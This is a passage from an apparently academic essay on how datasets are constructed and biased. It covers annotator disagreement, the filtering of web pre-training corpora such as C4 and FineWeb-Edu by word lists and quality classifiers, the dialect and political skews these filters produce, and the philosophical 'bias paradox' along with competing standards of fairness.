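| Separate predictions | Each annotator's or group's answers | Who disagreed with whom |

Wulczyn and colleagues found that models trained on soft labels for their Wikipedia comments worked better than models trained on majority votes. In the example with two groups, the soft label would be about 0.32 if enough people judged the comment. But it would also be about 0.32 if there were no groups and every annotator had a 32% chance of flagging it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which annotator gave which answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset of chatbot preferences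 that allows more of this kind of comparison because it has judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts.

In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) used about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 American adults to train a model that predicts how different groups will react to a political image, such as whether Democratic women or Republican men will view it more favourably. Some images divide people by party, others by another characteristic, and some hardly at all. An average rating would hide these differences, which political scientists want to study.

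Keeping every answer has drawbacks. With money for 10,000 judgments, a project can label 10,000 comments once or 1,000 comments ten times. Basile and colleagues also acknowledge that standard training methods are often designed for a single label and that models are harder to test without one right answer. Plank found that most papers proposing methods that keep every answer still tested them against single merged labels, which does not measure how well a model predicts disagreement between people.

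A cheaper option is to ask a language model to answer as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Telling the model which group to represent shifted all of its ratings up or down together, and the direction was not reliably related to the group. The shift sometimes brought the ratings closer to people's, but only when the model's original ratings had been too high or too low.

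### Is some disagreement just carelessness?

One objection to keeping every answer is that some annotators don't read the question. Plank accepts that errors exist and are hard to separate from real differences of opinion, as do Xu and colleagues. Asking the same person twice helps, as the ratings of "Hello" show, but people can be consistent and still misunderstand the task. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may give consistent answers to different questions. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the question instead of treating the answers as a conflict of values.

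Sirotkina similarly separates disagreement that a project can reduce from disagreement that it should keep. A project can fix or correct for unclear categories, poor images, badly designed tasks and differences in skill. When people understand the task and still differ because of their social or political identity, Sirotkina recommends keeping their answers separate. Many real cases involve both kinds of disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a statistical test of whether a shared truth or individual truths better fit the labels for a given task.

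Medicine shows why the distinction matters. Basile and colleagues want to apply perspectivism there too. They cite pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides, whose agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It helps a doctor to know that experts disagree about a slide, but some of those experts may turn out to have been wrong, as with radiologists reading scans.

### A system still has to decide

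Even when a disagreement is real, a website must either delete a comment or leave it up. Suppose a model has learned that members of Group 1 flag a comment with probability $p_1 = 0.2$ and members of Group 2 with probability $p_2 = 0.8$. If the website gives Group 2 a share $s$ of the say, the comment's score is

$$(1-s)\,p_1 + s\,p_2$$

This is 0.32 when $s$ is 0.2 and 0.5 when $s$ is 0.5. The website still has to choose both $s$ and the score at which it deletes a comment, but keeping the disagreement lets it choose $s$ deliberately. Otherwise, $s$ would depend on who happened to sign up for the work. If the comment is an insult aimed at Group 2, for example, the website might have good reason to give that group more than 20% of the weight.

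Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which has to issue one ruling but records the opinions of the judges who disagreed, so later judges can see that the case was close and why. A content filter could similarly send divisive comments to a human moderator, along with both groups' predicted reactions.

Another option is to choose the pool itself more fairly. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lottery, to the people whose ratings train a chatbot. Developers must first decide which population the panel should represent, and a chatbot may have users in nearly every country.

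## Is text collected from the web also constructed?

The argument that people construct datasets may not apply to the pre-training corpora from which language models first learn. Developers need no annotators for these corpora, and the people who wrote the text had their own reasons for writing it. There is also so much text that a single decision by a developer might hardly matter. One public collection, DCLM-Pool, contains more than 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Following a page from the web into a corpus is one way to test whether the argument applies.

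### From a crawl to a corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of part of the web. It collects them with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page. C4, the corpus with the unedited list of obscenities, starts from the April 2019 copy. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared three versions of C4.

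| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Cleaned, but without using the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Cleaned, using the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

Only about 11% of the tokens remained after cleaning. The cleaning rules deleted lines with fewer than three words or no punctuation mark at the end, and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove menus and buttons, but they would also delete a poem without full stops.

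Google's collection of patents supplied more text than any other site. About 51% of the pages were hosted on computers in the United States. Nigeria has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations but hosted only 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Hosting location is a rough guide to where the writers live, because people often host their sites abroad, but the gap is very large.

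A program then estimates the probability that each page is in a given language, and the developer sets the minimum for keeping it. C4 includes only pages with a probability of at least 0.99 of being in English, while some other corpora use a minimum of 0.5. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four language detectors on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. When the pages that one detector scored lowest were removed, pages from Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to be removed as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages gave the same text in English and Chinese, and some English pages contained many foreign names. The topics of the sites explained part of the difference, but Asian pages still scored lowest when topic and length were equal.

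Developers also delete repeated text, such as the privacy policies that appear on thousands of sites. They have to decide how similar two passages must be to count as copies. A passage that a thousand sites reprinted may then appear only once in the corpus, which makes the corpus less like the web that people see.

### What the word list removed

C4's list of "bad" words came from a search engine, whose developers had used it to block rude search suggestions. Filtering with the list removed only 8% of C4's cleaned pages but 21% of its tokens, so the removed pages were unusually long. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of these pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual, while others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

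Dodge and colleagues then estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million Twitter messages and census data.

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list was also more likely to remove pages with words for sexual orientations than pages with words for racial or ethnic groups. The researchers read 50 removed pages that contained "gay" or "lesbian" and found that 36% of those with "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removed pages in this small sample were therefore the kind the list's users wanted to remove, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

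Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. But the researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates for ordinary sentences must be much lower. Two students who read a sample would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. This figure may be too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed.

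### Choosing examples of good text

Some developers also use a quality filter that compares each page with text they consider good. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues replicated the filter from OpenAI's description.

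The filter is the same kind of model as the simple comment filter, with weights for words and short phrases. It is also trained on labelled examples, but the developers labelled whole collections instead of individual texts. They counted every text from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, or a set of pages recommended by Reddit users as good, and every text from a random sample of Common Crawl as bad. They then used the filter to extend those labels to billions of pages, so the claim that nobody labelled the pre-training text is only partly true.

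If the filter learns from equally many examples of each kind, the best score it can give a text $x$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + c(x)}$$

where $r(x)$ is how common such text is in the chosen collections and $c(x)$ is how common it is in the crawl. Text that is four times as common in the chosen collections as in the crawl would score 0.8. Nothing in the formula concerns whether the text is true or well written. A clear, accurate page will get a low score if it uses the language of an ordinary web page.

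Gururangan and colleagues ran the replica on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools to see whose writing scored well. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

Newspapers also scored higher if their schools were larger or in richer, more urban or better-educated areas. Each effect was modest, but they add up. Consider two schools of equal size, one in an entirely urban county and an area where 60% of adults have degrees, and the other in an entirely rural county and an area where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Gururangan and colleagues' estimates put the first school's newspaper about 11 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation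 between schools, so where a student lived was a poor guide to how an article would score.

The filter's scores also had little relation to other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets did not score significantly differently. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' grade was only 0.12. The exam question affected the filter's score far more, and essays about advertising scored highest. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. OpenAI did not build the filter to check facts or mark essays, however. These tests show that "quality" is a misleading name for what the filter measures, but they can't show whether the filter made GPT-3 a better model.

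Lucy and colleagues compared more of the filters developers had used up to 2023. Topic usually affected a quality score more than where the site's owner came from. Keeping only the top tenth of pages, as scored by a filter based on Reddit recommendations, would retain 43% of game developers' pages. Dropping only the bottom tenth would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. Scores depended on a filter's method as well as its examples of good text. Two filters that both used Wikipedia for those examples ranked topics quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38.

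Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages with every filter. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its scores, another result that critics might not expect.

People wrote these pages whether or not a developer kept them, so the makers of a corpus constructed the selection, not the text. This fits the modest version of the claim that data are constructed, and it matters most when someone treats a corpus as representative of how people write.

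### African American Language in twelve corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, which Dodge and colleagues call African American English, in 12 public corpora. This variety of English has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for something habitual, as in "He be driving". They used the same dialect model as Dodge and colleagues, which labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language in most of the corpora, and only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers keep only educational pages.

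Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the documents from C4. They found recognisable features of African American Language in 45% of those to which the model had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts with these features, the readers thought 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their advertising.

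The percentages are therefore very rough. The true share could be even lower, or it could be higher if the dialect model also missed many real examples. Dodge and colleagues' finding that the word list removed 42% of pages in this dialect has the same problem, since some of those pages may have been lists of song titles. Without the word list, the share in C4 would rise only from 0.07% to 0.11%, so most of the scarcity must come from the crawl or the other filters.

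Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on web pages, half in African American Language and half in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average. But those pages were about a third shorter, and Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters they tested scored short pages lower. Comparing pages of equal length would show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

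They also report that more than a quarter of the African American texts left in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce. This evidence is weaker because their three readers hardly agreed on which texts were inappropriate and did not agree at all on which reinforced stereotypes.

### From the corpus to the model

*Data Caricatures* examined the corpora as a possible source of bias but did not train models on them, so these figures don't show what a model does. Later writers have sometimes gone further. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models spoke fairly well of African Americans when a prompt named their race, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. After citing Deas and colleagues, the paper calls models' poor grasp of dialect "a direct result" of gaps in the training data. That may be right, but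 the difference between named race and dialect was greatest in models that developers had trained on people's ratings, so later training probably affected the result too.

Dodge and colleagues measured both a corpus and a model. They tested a question-answering model built on C4 with 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Of 15 ethnic groups, Jewish people were among those the model's answers were most favourable to, and Arabs were among those they were least favourable to. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Both results were more favourable to Jewish people than to Arabs, but Dodge and colleagues say that they did not show a causal link.

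For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
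| OLMo 3, more heavily filtered text for the end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Most documents were neutral. On a test set of news articles, the sorting models recognised 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

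Ceron and colleagues then measured stances on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For the documents, they used

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it. If 60 support it and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. OLMo 3 already leaned in the same directions before its training on example answers, which suggests that those examples did not create the lean.

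Ceron and colleagues warn that this correlation does not establish a cause. It is also less specific to a model's own corpus than it looks, because the pre-training corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. OLMo 3's stances, for example, correlated at 0.92 with its own corpus. They must therefore correlate at 0.77 or higher with a corpus it never trained on, if that corpus correlates at 0.96 with its own. The study therefore can't separate the effect of one developer's selection from the effect of political opinion in English-language web text generally.

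To show that a choice about the corpus changes a model, researchers have to train the model both ways. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a dataset of images with text, cites one such experiment. Keeping only English examples made a model worse at understanding other cultures and worse for poorer groups. It also raised the model's scores on Western-centred benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those would have judged the filter a success.

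### Text written by models

Some pre-training text now comes from other models. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, and Wilson and colleagues report that models generated around 40% of them. Developers who generate text choose which model to use, what to ask it for, and which outputs to keep. The text also reflects that model's own training, including any human ratings used in it.

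*BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates text in Indian languages, shows how much the request given to a model can affect the stereotypes in its text. Its developers measured stereotypes in their Hindi text by comparing how closely words for different groups were associated with particular other words, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 2 is the maximum. Gender stereotypes scored 1.58 in stories and 1.21 in imitation Reddit posts. Caste stereotypes ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 and were strongest in text that the model wrote in the character of a particular person.

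Generated text isn't always more biased than the web, though. The project's textbook-style Hindi scored 1.14 for religion, compared with 1.43 for the web pages the developers generated it from.

Developers can also include machine-written text in a corpus unintentionally. More than 10% of the patents in C4 came from countries that require applications in a language other than English, and Google had translated many of these by machine. As a result, C4 contains some translation errors as examples of English text.

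Developers also use models to select which human writing stays in a corpus. For FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model rate pages for educational value, then trained a smaller program to copy its ratings. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended this standard to more than 100 languages. They had a model translate about five million pages into English, scored the translations with the English filter, and trained a program to predict those scores from the original pages. The program therefore scores a page in Basque by a standard that someone wrote for English.

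### A view from the humanities

Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) modelled *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* on boyd and Crawford's questions about big data. They make eight claims about generative AI, several of which concern training data. They say that AI can never be "representative", and advise developers to describe the perspectives in the dataset they have instead of looking for a representative one. Historians of slavery already work with archives that record enslaved people mostly from their owners' perspective. These historians try to mark what is missing, because no statistical correction can recover it.

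Klein and colleagues also object to treating training text as "oil", as if any barrel were as good as another. They want developers to record details such as a book's date, genre and origin, and to consider whether a smaller model trained on carefully chosen text would suit a task better. One of their examples is a language model that researchers are training only on nineteenth-century English writing, to run experiments about the past.

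They are right that no corpus could represent everything people have said, but a corpus can represent a defined population well or badly. C4, for instance, is a poor sample of the English that Nigerians write, and adding more Nigerian pages would improve it. The nineteenth-century model's training data is a good example of a special-purpose corpus, but it doesn't show that a small, carefully chosen collection could replace a large one for general use.

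Leaving text out isn't always harmful. Klein and colleagues point out that writers of fan fiction often expect privacy even though they publish on the open web, and that Māori broadcasters have created a licence to control how others use their language data. Lucy and colleagues say some site owners would rather developers didn't use their pages. A filter that removes more of a group's writing might occasionally do what the group's members want, but only by accident, since nobody asked them.

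### Does filtering work, and does scale dilute its effects?

Developers answer complaints about quality filters by saying that the filters produce better models. Sabolčec and colleagues report that earlier English filters let models reach the same benchmark scores with as little as a tenth of the text. In their own experiments, they kept the top 10% of pages in each language. A model with a billion parameters trained on those pages averaged 41.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for one trained on text filtered only by simpler rules. This is good evidence that the filter caused the improvement, because the researchers changed only the training text.

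The gain was uneven. The score rose from 38.8% to 49.0% on English school science questions, but only from 54.3% to 54.7% on a test of how everyday scenes continue. One would expect a filter that selects educational pages to help most with exam questions. For a larger model, Sabolčec and colleagues filtered the data only in the last stage of a long training run, and the average score rose by less than one point.

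They also checked for cultural harm. On a test of regional knowledge, the filtered models did slightly better than the others. On a separate test of cultural knowledge, the larger model did about as well with their filter as with one that used examples from each language. But they did not report a result on that second test for text without a quality filter, so we can't tell from it whether quality filtering reduces a model's cultural knowledge.

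Other results suggest that how strictly to filter depends on circumstances. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better when trained several times on a small, strictly filtered collection than when trained once on a larger, less filtered one. Gururangan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which filtering too aggressively with the GPT-3 method made models worse. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the best share of pages to keep depends on the developer's computing power. It also found that quality filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep don't particularly resemble the chosen examples. If so, developers could perhaps get much of the benefit from a filter that rejects obvious junk without ranking the remaining pages against Wikipedia.

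The other defence, that scale and variety dilute any one choice, fails when a rule applies to every page. If a filter keeps 58% of pages in one dialect and 93.8% in another, the first dialect's pages become 38% less common relative to the second's, whether the crawl has a million pages or a trillion. The benchmark gains are further evidence, because filtering could not improve a model if selection made no difference.

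Scale does help in another respect, because a tiny share of a huge corpus can still be a lot of text. In Dolma, a corpus of 2.5 billion documents, the dialect model classified about 3.1 million as African American Language. Even if most of those classifications were wrong, hundreds of thousands could be correct. How well a model learns a dialect may depend more on the number of documents in that dialect than on their share of the corpus, but none of these studies tested this.

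The evidence on variety is also mixed. Ceron and colleagues found that corpora with different makers and filters leaned the same way on all eight political issues and differed mainly in how strongly they leaned. This supports the developers' view that no single filter determines a corpus's overall politics. But all those corpora are mostly in English and draw heavily on the web, and combining them would not dilute the effects of choices their makers share.

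## If no dataset is neutral, what does it mean to call one biased?

Because building a dataset always involves choices like these, some critics conclude that every dataset is biased. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, write that "data always remains biased". Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020), in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, refer to "the inevitability of bias" in training data. Both papers also criticise particular systems for bias, such as face-analysis programs that do worst on darker-skinned women. If every dataset is biased, it isn't clear what calling a particular system biased adds.

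### The bias paradox

As an argument, the difficulty looks like this:

1. Every dataset reflects choices about what to record and how.
2. No such choice is neutral.
3. A dataset that reflects choices that are not neutral is biased.
4. Therefore every dataset is biased.
5. Therefore the word "biased" does not separate bad datasets from good ones.

The philosopher Louise Antony described the same problem in feminist criticism of science in 1993 and named it the "bias paradox". Feminist philosophers had rejected the ideal of an impartial observer but also held that women really were oppressed. According to *The bias paradox*, these commitments are hard to combine because without impartiality, at least as an ideal, there seem to be no principled criteria for preferring one perspective to another. *Philosophy of Science Analytic Feminist Approaches* raises the question of how anyone can criticise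 gender bias as bad for knowledge while holding that society shapes all scientific knowledge. Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that the problem applies to anyone who gives up absolute impartiality, not only to feminists. That includes many critics of datasets, who already face the charge of relativism.

Antony (2022) argues in *The Importance of Being Partial* that bias is neither good nor bad in itself. Stage magicians entertain audiences with biased coins, but betting with such a coin is wrong when the other players assume it is fair. The coin is equally biased in both cases, so the wrong must lie in how someone uses it.

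Some bias in this neutral sense is unavoidable. When a program trained on a thousand photographs classifies a new one, those photographs do not determine which resemblances matter, so the program needs some tendency to favour one answer over the others. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends a view on which any such tendency is a bias, whether it does good or harm. Johnson has also compared the stereotypes that algorithms pick up from data with implicit bias in people. Stinson (2025) objects in *Fuck the Algorithm* that this comparison covers only biased datasets, not bias in the algorithms themselves.

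Other philosophers use "bias" only for a systematic departure from a genuine norm. On their usage, step 3 is false. The makers of MNIST chose to shrink their images of handwritten digits, but a choice doesn't have to depart from a norm.

The argument seems to work because "biased" changes meaning. In step 3 it means only that somebody's choices affected the data, but by step 5 it is a criticism. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complain that this double use confuses the whole debate. Step 5 would be doubtful even if the meaning stayed the same, since we can tell a good thermometer from a bad one even though every thermometer has some error.

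### Biased compared with what?

In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) define algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from some norm or standard. Their main example is a university that uses past students' records to predict which students will succeed. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 30% of the students commute and the rest live on campus. The records could be biased against commuters in three ways.

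| Standard | How the records or their use depart from it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The population | Commuters are 30% of students but 10% of the records, because staff handed out a survey at a campus office that commuters rarely visit. | Collect more commuters' records. |
| The true quantity | 80% of both groups graduate. The records count good first-year grades as success, and only 60% of commuters get them, compared with 80% of the others. | Record graduation instead. |
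| A moral or legal standard | Commuters really do graduate less often, because required classes end after the last bus. The university uses accurate predictions to reject them. | Use the predictions to offer help, or move the classes. |

A dataset can have one of these faults without the others. A representative sample can contain the wrong label, and records with no errors can support an unjust decision. Fazelpour and Danks point out that the same code might harm a minority if a university uses it for admissions, but benefit that minority if the university uses it to offer support.

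Legal standards can be fairly definite. Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, selecting 45% of one group and 30% of another is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact, because 30% is less than four-fifths of 45%, which is 36%. Moral standards are harder to agree on, as Leavy and colleagues show with counts for the COMPAS risk score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
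|---|---|---|
| Share of those rated high-risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those who did not reoffend but were rated high-risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended but were rated low-risk | 28% | 48% |

(Leavy and colleagues give 47% where the table has 45%, because one of their totals does not match their counts.) A high-risk rating was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants, so the score looks fair by that standard. But Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get that rating.

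Better data on the same people might not remove the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in Group 1 and 25 in Group 2 will reoffend. In each group, a score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In Group 1 it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who will not reoffend, an error rate of 40%. In Group 2 it flags 25 people, including 10 of the 75 who will not reoffend, an error rate of 13%. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that standards like these conflict except in rare cases.

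"Biased" is therefore a bit like "tall", which means little until we know whether the speaker is talking about children or basketball players. The choice of standard isn't arbitrary, even though people can disagree about it. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is worse than releasing a dangerous one has a reason to care most about the second row of the table.

### The world and the records

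In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) explain why researchers who all want fair algorithms propose conflicting methods. They separate the "construct space", which contains people's true characteristics, from the "observed space", which contains what somebody has recorded about them. A college might want to admit applicants with grit, for example, but it has only their answers to a questionnaire. This is the distinction between Y and R from the patient example, applied to everything that goes into a decision.

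Friedler and colleagues call a decision rule $f$ fair if people who are truly similar get similar results:

$$d(x,y) \le \varepsilon \implies d'(f(x),f(y)) \le \varepsilon'$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two people truly are, $d'$ measures how far apart their results are, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are small numbers. Nobody can check this directly, because $d$ depends on unrecorded characteristics. Any guarantee of fairness therefore needs an assumption about how the records relate to the people.

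One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are close to the truth. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups have essentially the same true abilities, so any large difference between their records comes from how the data were recorded. Suppose applicants in Group 1 average 70 on a test and those in Group 2 average 60. Ana, from Group 1, scored 68, and Ben, from Group 2, scored 62.

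| What explains the ten-point gap | Ana's corrected score | Ben's corrected score | Who should get the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real difference in ability | 68 | 62 | Ana |
| The test | 68 | 72 | Ben |
| The test for six points, ability for four | 68 | 68 | Neither has the better claim |

The scores are the same in every row. If the scores are accurate, a college that equalises the groups will treat Ana unfairly. If the groups are really equal, a college that takes the scores at face value will discriminate against Ben. Friedler and colleagues prove general versions of these results and conclude that no method works under both assumptions. Many fairness methods equalise results between groups, as demographic parity does, and so assume that the groups are really equal, often without their designers saying so.

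Friedler and colleagues also recognise the mixed case in the last row, where the groups truly differ and the test exaggerates the difference. Equalising the results will then discriminate against the group with more ability. Even perfect records would not make a yes-or-no decision entirely fair by their definition, because two nearly identical people can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

The choice between the assumptions is partly factual. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which is evidence against taking those scores at face value. But the choice also involves a value judgment that more evidence about the test would not settle. A college may decide to treat groups as equal because it thinks applicants shouldn't lose places over the quality of their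 neighbourhood school, even if the school affected what they can now do.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) stresses that the construct space is unknowable. This is true of some characteristics but not of all. Researchers could compare patients' predicted costs with their blood tests, and a college can follow up the students it admits. Such checks could make one of the assumptions much harder to believe, even though they would not measure grit perfectly.

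### Fitness for a purpose

One response to the paradox is to ask whether a dataset is good enough for a stated use, rather than whether it is biased in general. Högberg and colleagues' "situated reliability" is one form of this approach. The approach requires no neutral dataset, and people can test the answer. It also explains how Michael Lyons could defend his photographs of posed expressions as material for an experiment on perception and still warn researchers against using them to test emotion recognition.

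It also makes sense of the Wikipedia comment filter, which improved after Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages that were probably unlike real comments. The additions made the data better for flagging abuse without flagging the word "gay", even though they made it more biased if bias means departure from the population.

The main weakness of judging a dataset by its fitness for a purpose is that the purpose itself may be bad. South Africa's central passbook records helped the apartheid government control where black people went, and more accurate records would have helped it more. A purpose may also be too vague to test. Fazelpour and Danks note that "student success" could mean grades, a prestigious employer, a high salary or the respect of fellow students, and each would produce a different model.

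Even a clear and decent purpose can leave out something important. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The list of names was accurate and suitable for dividing children into classes, but the boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so pupils whose names began with Z waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Most of these pupils were Chinese-Canadian. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

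### Comparing harms

Another response is to compare datasets by whom they harm, which would identify the Toronto case as biased. It would also correctly find no bias in a similar case that Stinson describes, where students were assigned to exam halls alphabetically and all but one of the roughly 80 students in the hall for the end of the alphabet were Asian. They had the same desks, light and paper as everyone else, so the sorting harmed nobody.

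The best argument for this approach is that most critics of algorithms care mainly about harm. We can say that one dataset leads to worse treatment than another without describing an ideal dataset. Leavy and colleagues favour something similar for regulation. They propose relying on established legal definitions of discrimination instead of the word "bias", which suggests that bias-free data are possible.

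But a dataset can cause harm without creating a difference between groups. Fazelpour and Danks call this kind of harm non-comparative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints. Suppose a medical program trained on dataset A misses 10% of illnesses in one group and 20% in another, while a program trained on dataset B misses 25% in both. A rule against discrimination could favour B because its error rates are equal, although patients in both groups would do better with A.

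The more serious difficulty is that who gets harmed usually depends on how people use a dataset, and the maker of a public dataset can't foresee every use. Even when the use is known, somebody has to weigh one harm against another. COMPAS gave wrong high-risk ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, and wrong low-risk ratings to a larger share of the white defendants who did. A court can't tell from these error rates how much worse one mistake is than the other.

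### Talking about power instead

Miceli and colleagues want researchers to look beyond bias to power. They open with Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015, its algorithm failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real, and Facebook cancelled their accounts. An engineer might say the training data contained too few such names. Miceli and colleagues call this explanation "not wrong" but insufficient, because it leaves out who decides what a real name is and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

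Miceli and colleagues make a good case that talk of bias can direct attention to the wrong people. Researchers often treat annotators' opinions as the source of bad labels and try to correct them. They interviewed annotators in Argentina and Venezuela, including a retired woman called Melba whose monthly pension was worth one US dollar. Someone who depends on this work, and can lose it by disobeying the instructions, has little opportunity to put her own opinions into the data. Miceli's earlier fieldwork at two annotation companies also found that clients decided how to label doubtful cases.

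Miceli and colleagues therefore propose studying the companies that order datasets as well as the people who label them. They ask what these companies want, how the market limits them, and how their demands affect working conditions. They would also expand dataset documentation so that a list of racial categories, for example, would come with an account of how the annotators matched people to them.

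This approach is better at explaining a dataset than at judging one. The manufacturer and users of the American health algorithm had the same power over patients whether the algorithm predicted costs or a combination of cost and health. Yet switching to the combination removed most of the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with equal scores. Researchers had to compare the scores with patients' health to see that the combination was better, and that is a fairly ordinary way to look for bias.

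The paradox also returns when Miceli and colleagues write that there is no apolitical standpoint from which to identify bias, and that data are, "just like truth", a product of "subjective and asymmetrical social relations". If truth were nothing more than that, a client could dismiss their account of low pay as one more worldview. But Melba's pension was in fact worth about a dollar, and their argument depends on readers believing this. They would lose nothing by adopting the modest version of the claim about data, which is that powerful people influence what the records contain but cannot make every record true.

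### What LeCun and Gebru disagreed about

Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued in 2020 over the program that rendered Barack Obama as a white man, and their disagreement was partly about which of these questions to ask. Stinson quotes LeCun's explanation that the program had learned from a collection that "mainly contains white people pics". LeCun had made a similar point in 2019, when he shared a *New York Times* article arguing that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

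Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected to attributing harms to dataset bias alone. She had co-written the Gender Shades audit, which people often cite as evidence that training data include too few darker-skinned women. In an interview that Miceli and colleagues quote, she said the problem was "not just bias in the training data" but also what is acceptable to do, and who has data and who doesn't.

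LeCun soon listed other causes himself, so he and Gebru agreed that training data can cause bias and that other things can too. LeCun was mainly explaining why a program had produced a certain picture, whereas Gebru was talking about what harms people and what developers ought to do about it. Stinson separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Finding the fault in the dataset doesn't settle whether the people who collected it, or those who released the program, should have known better.

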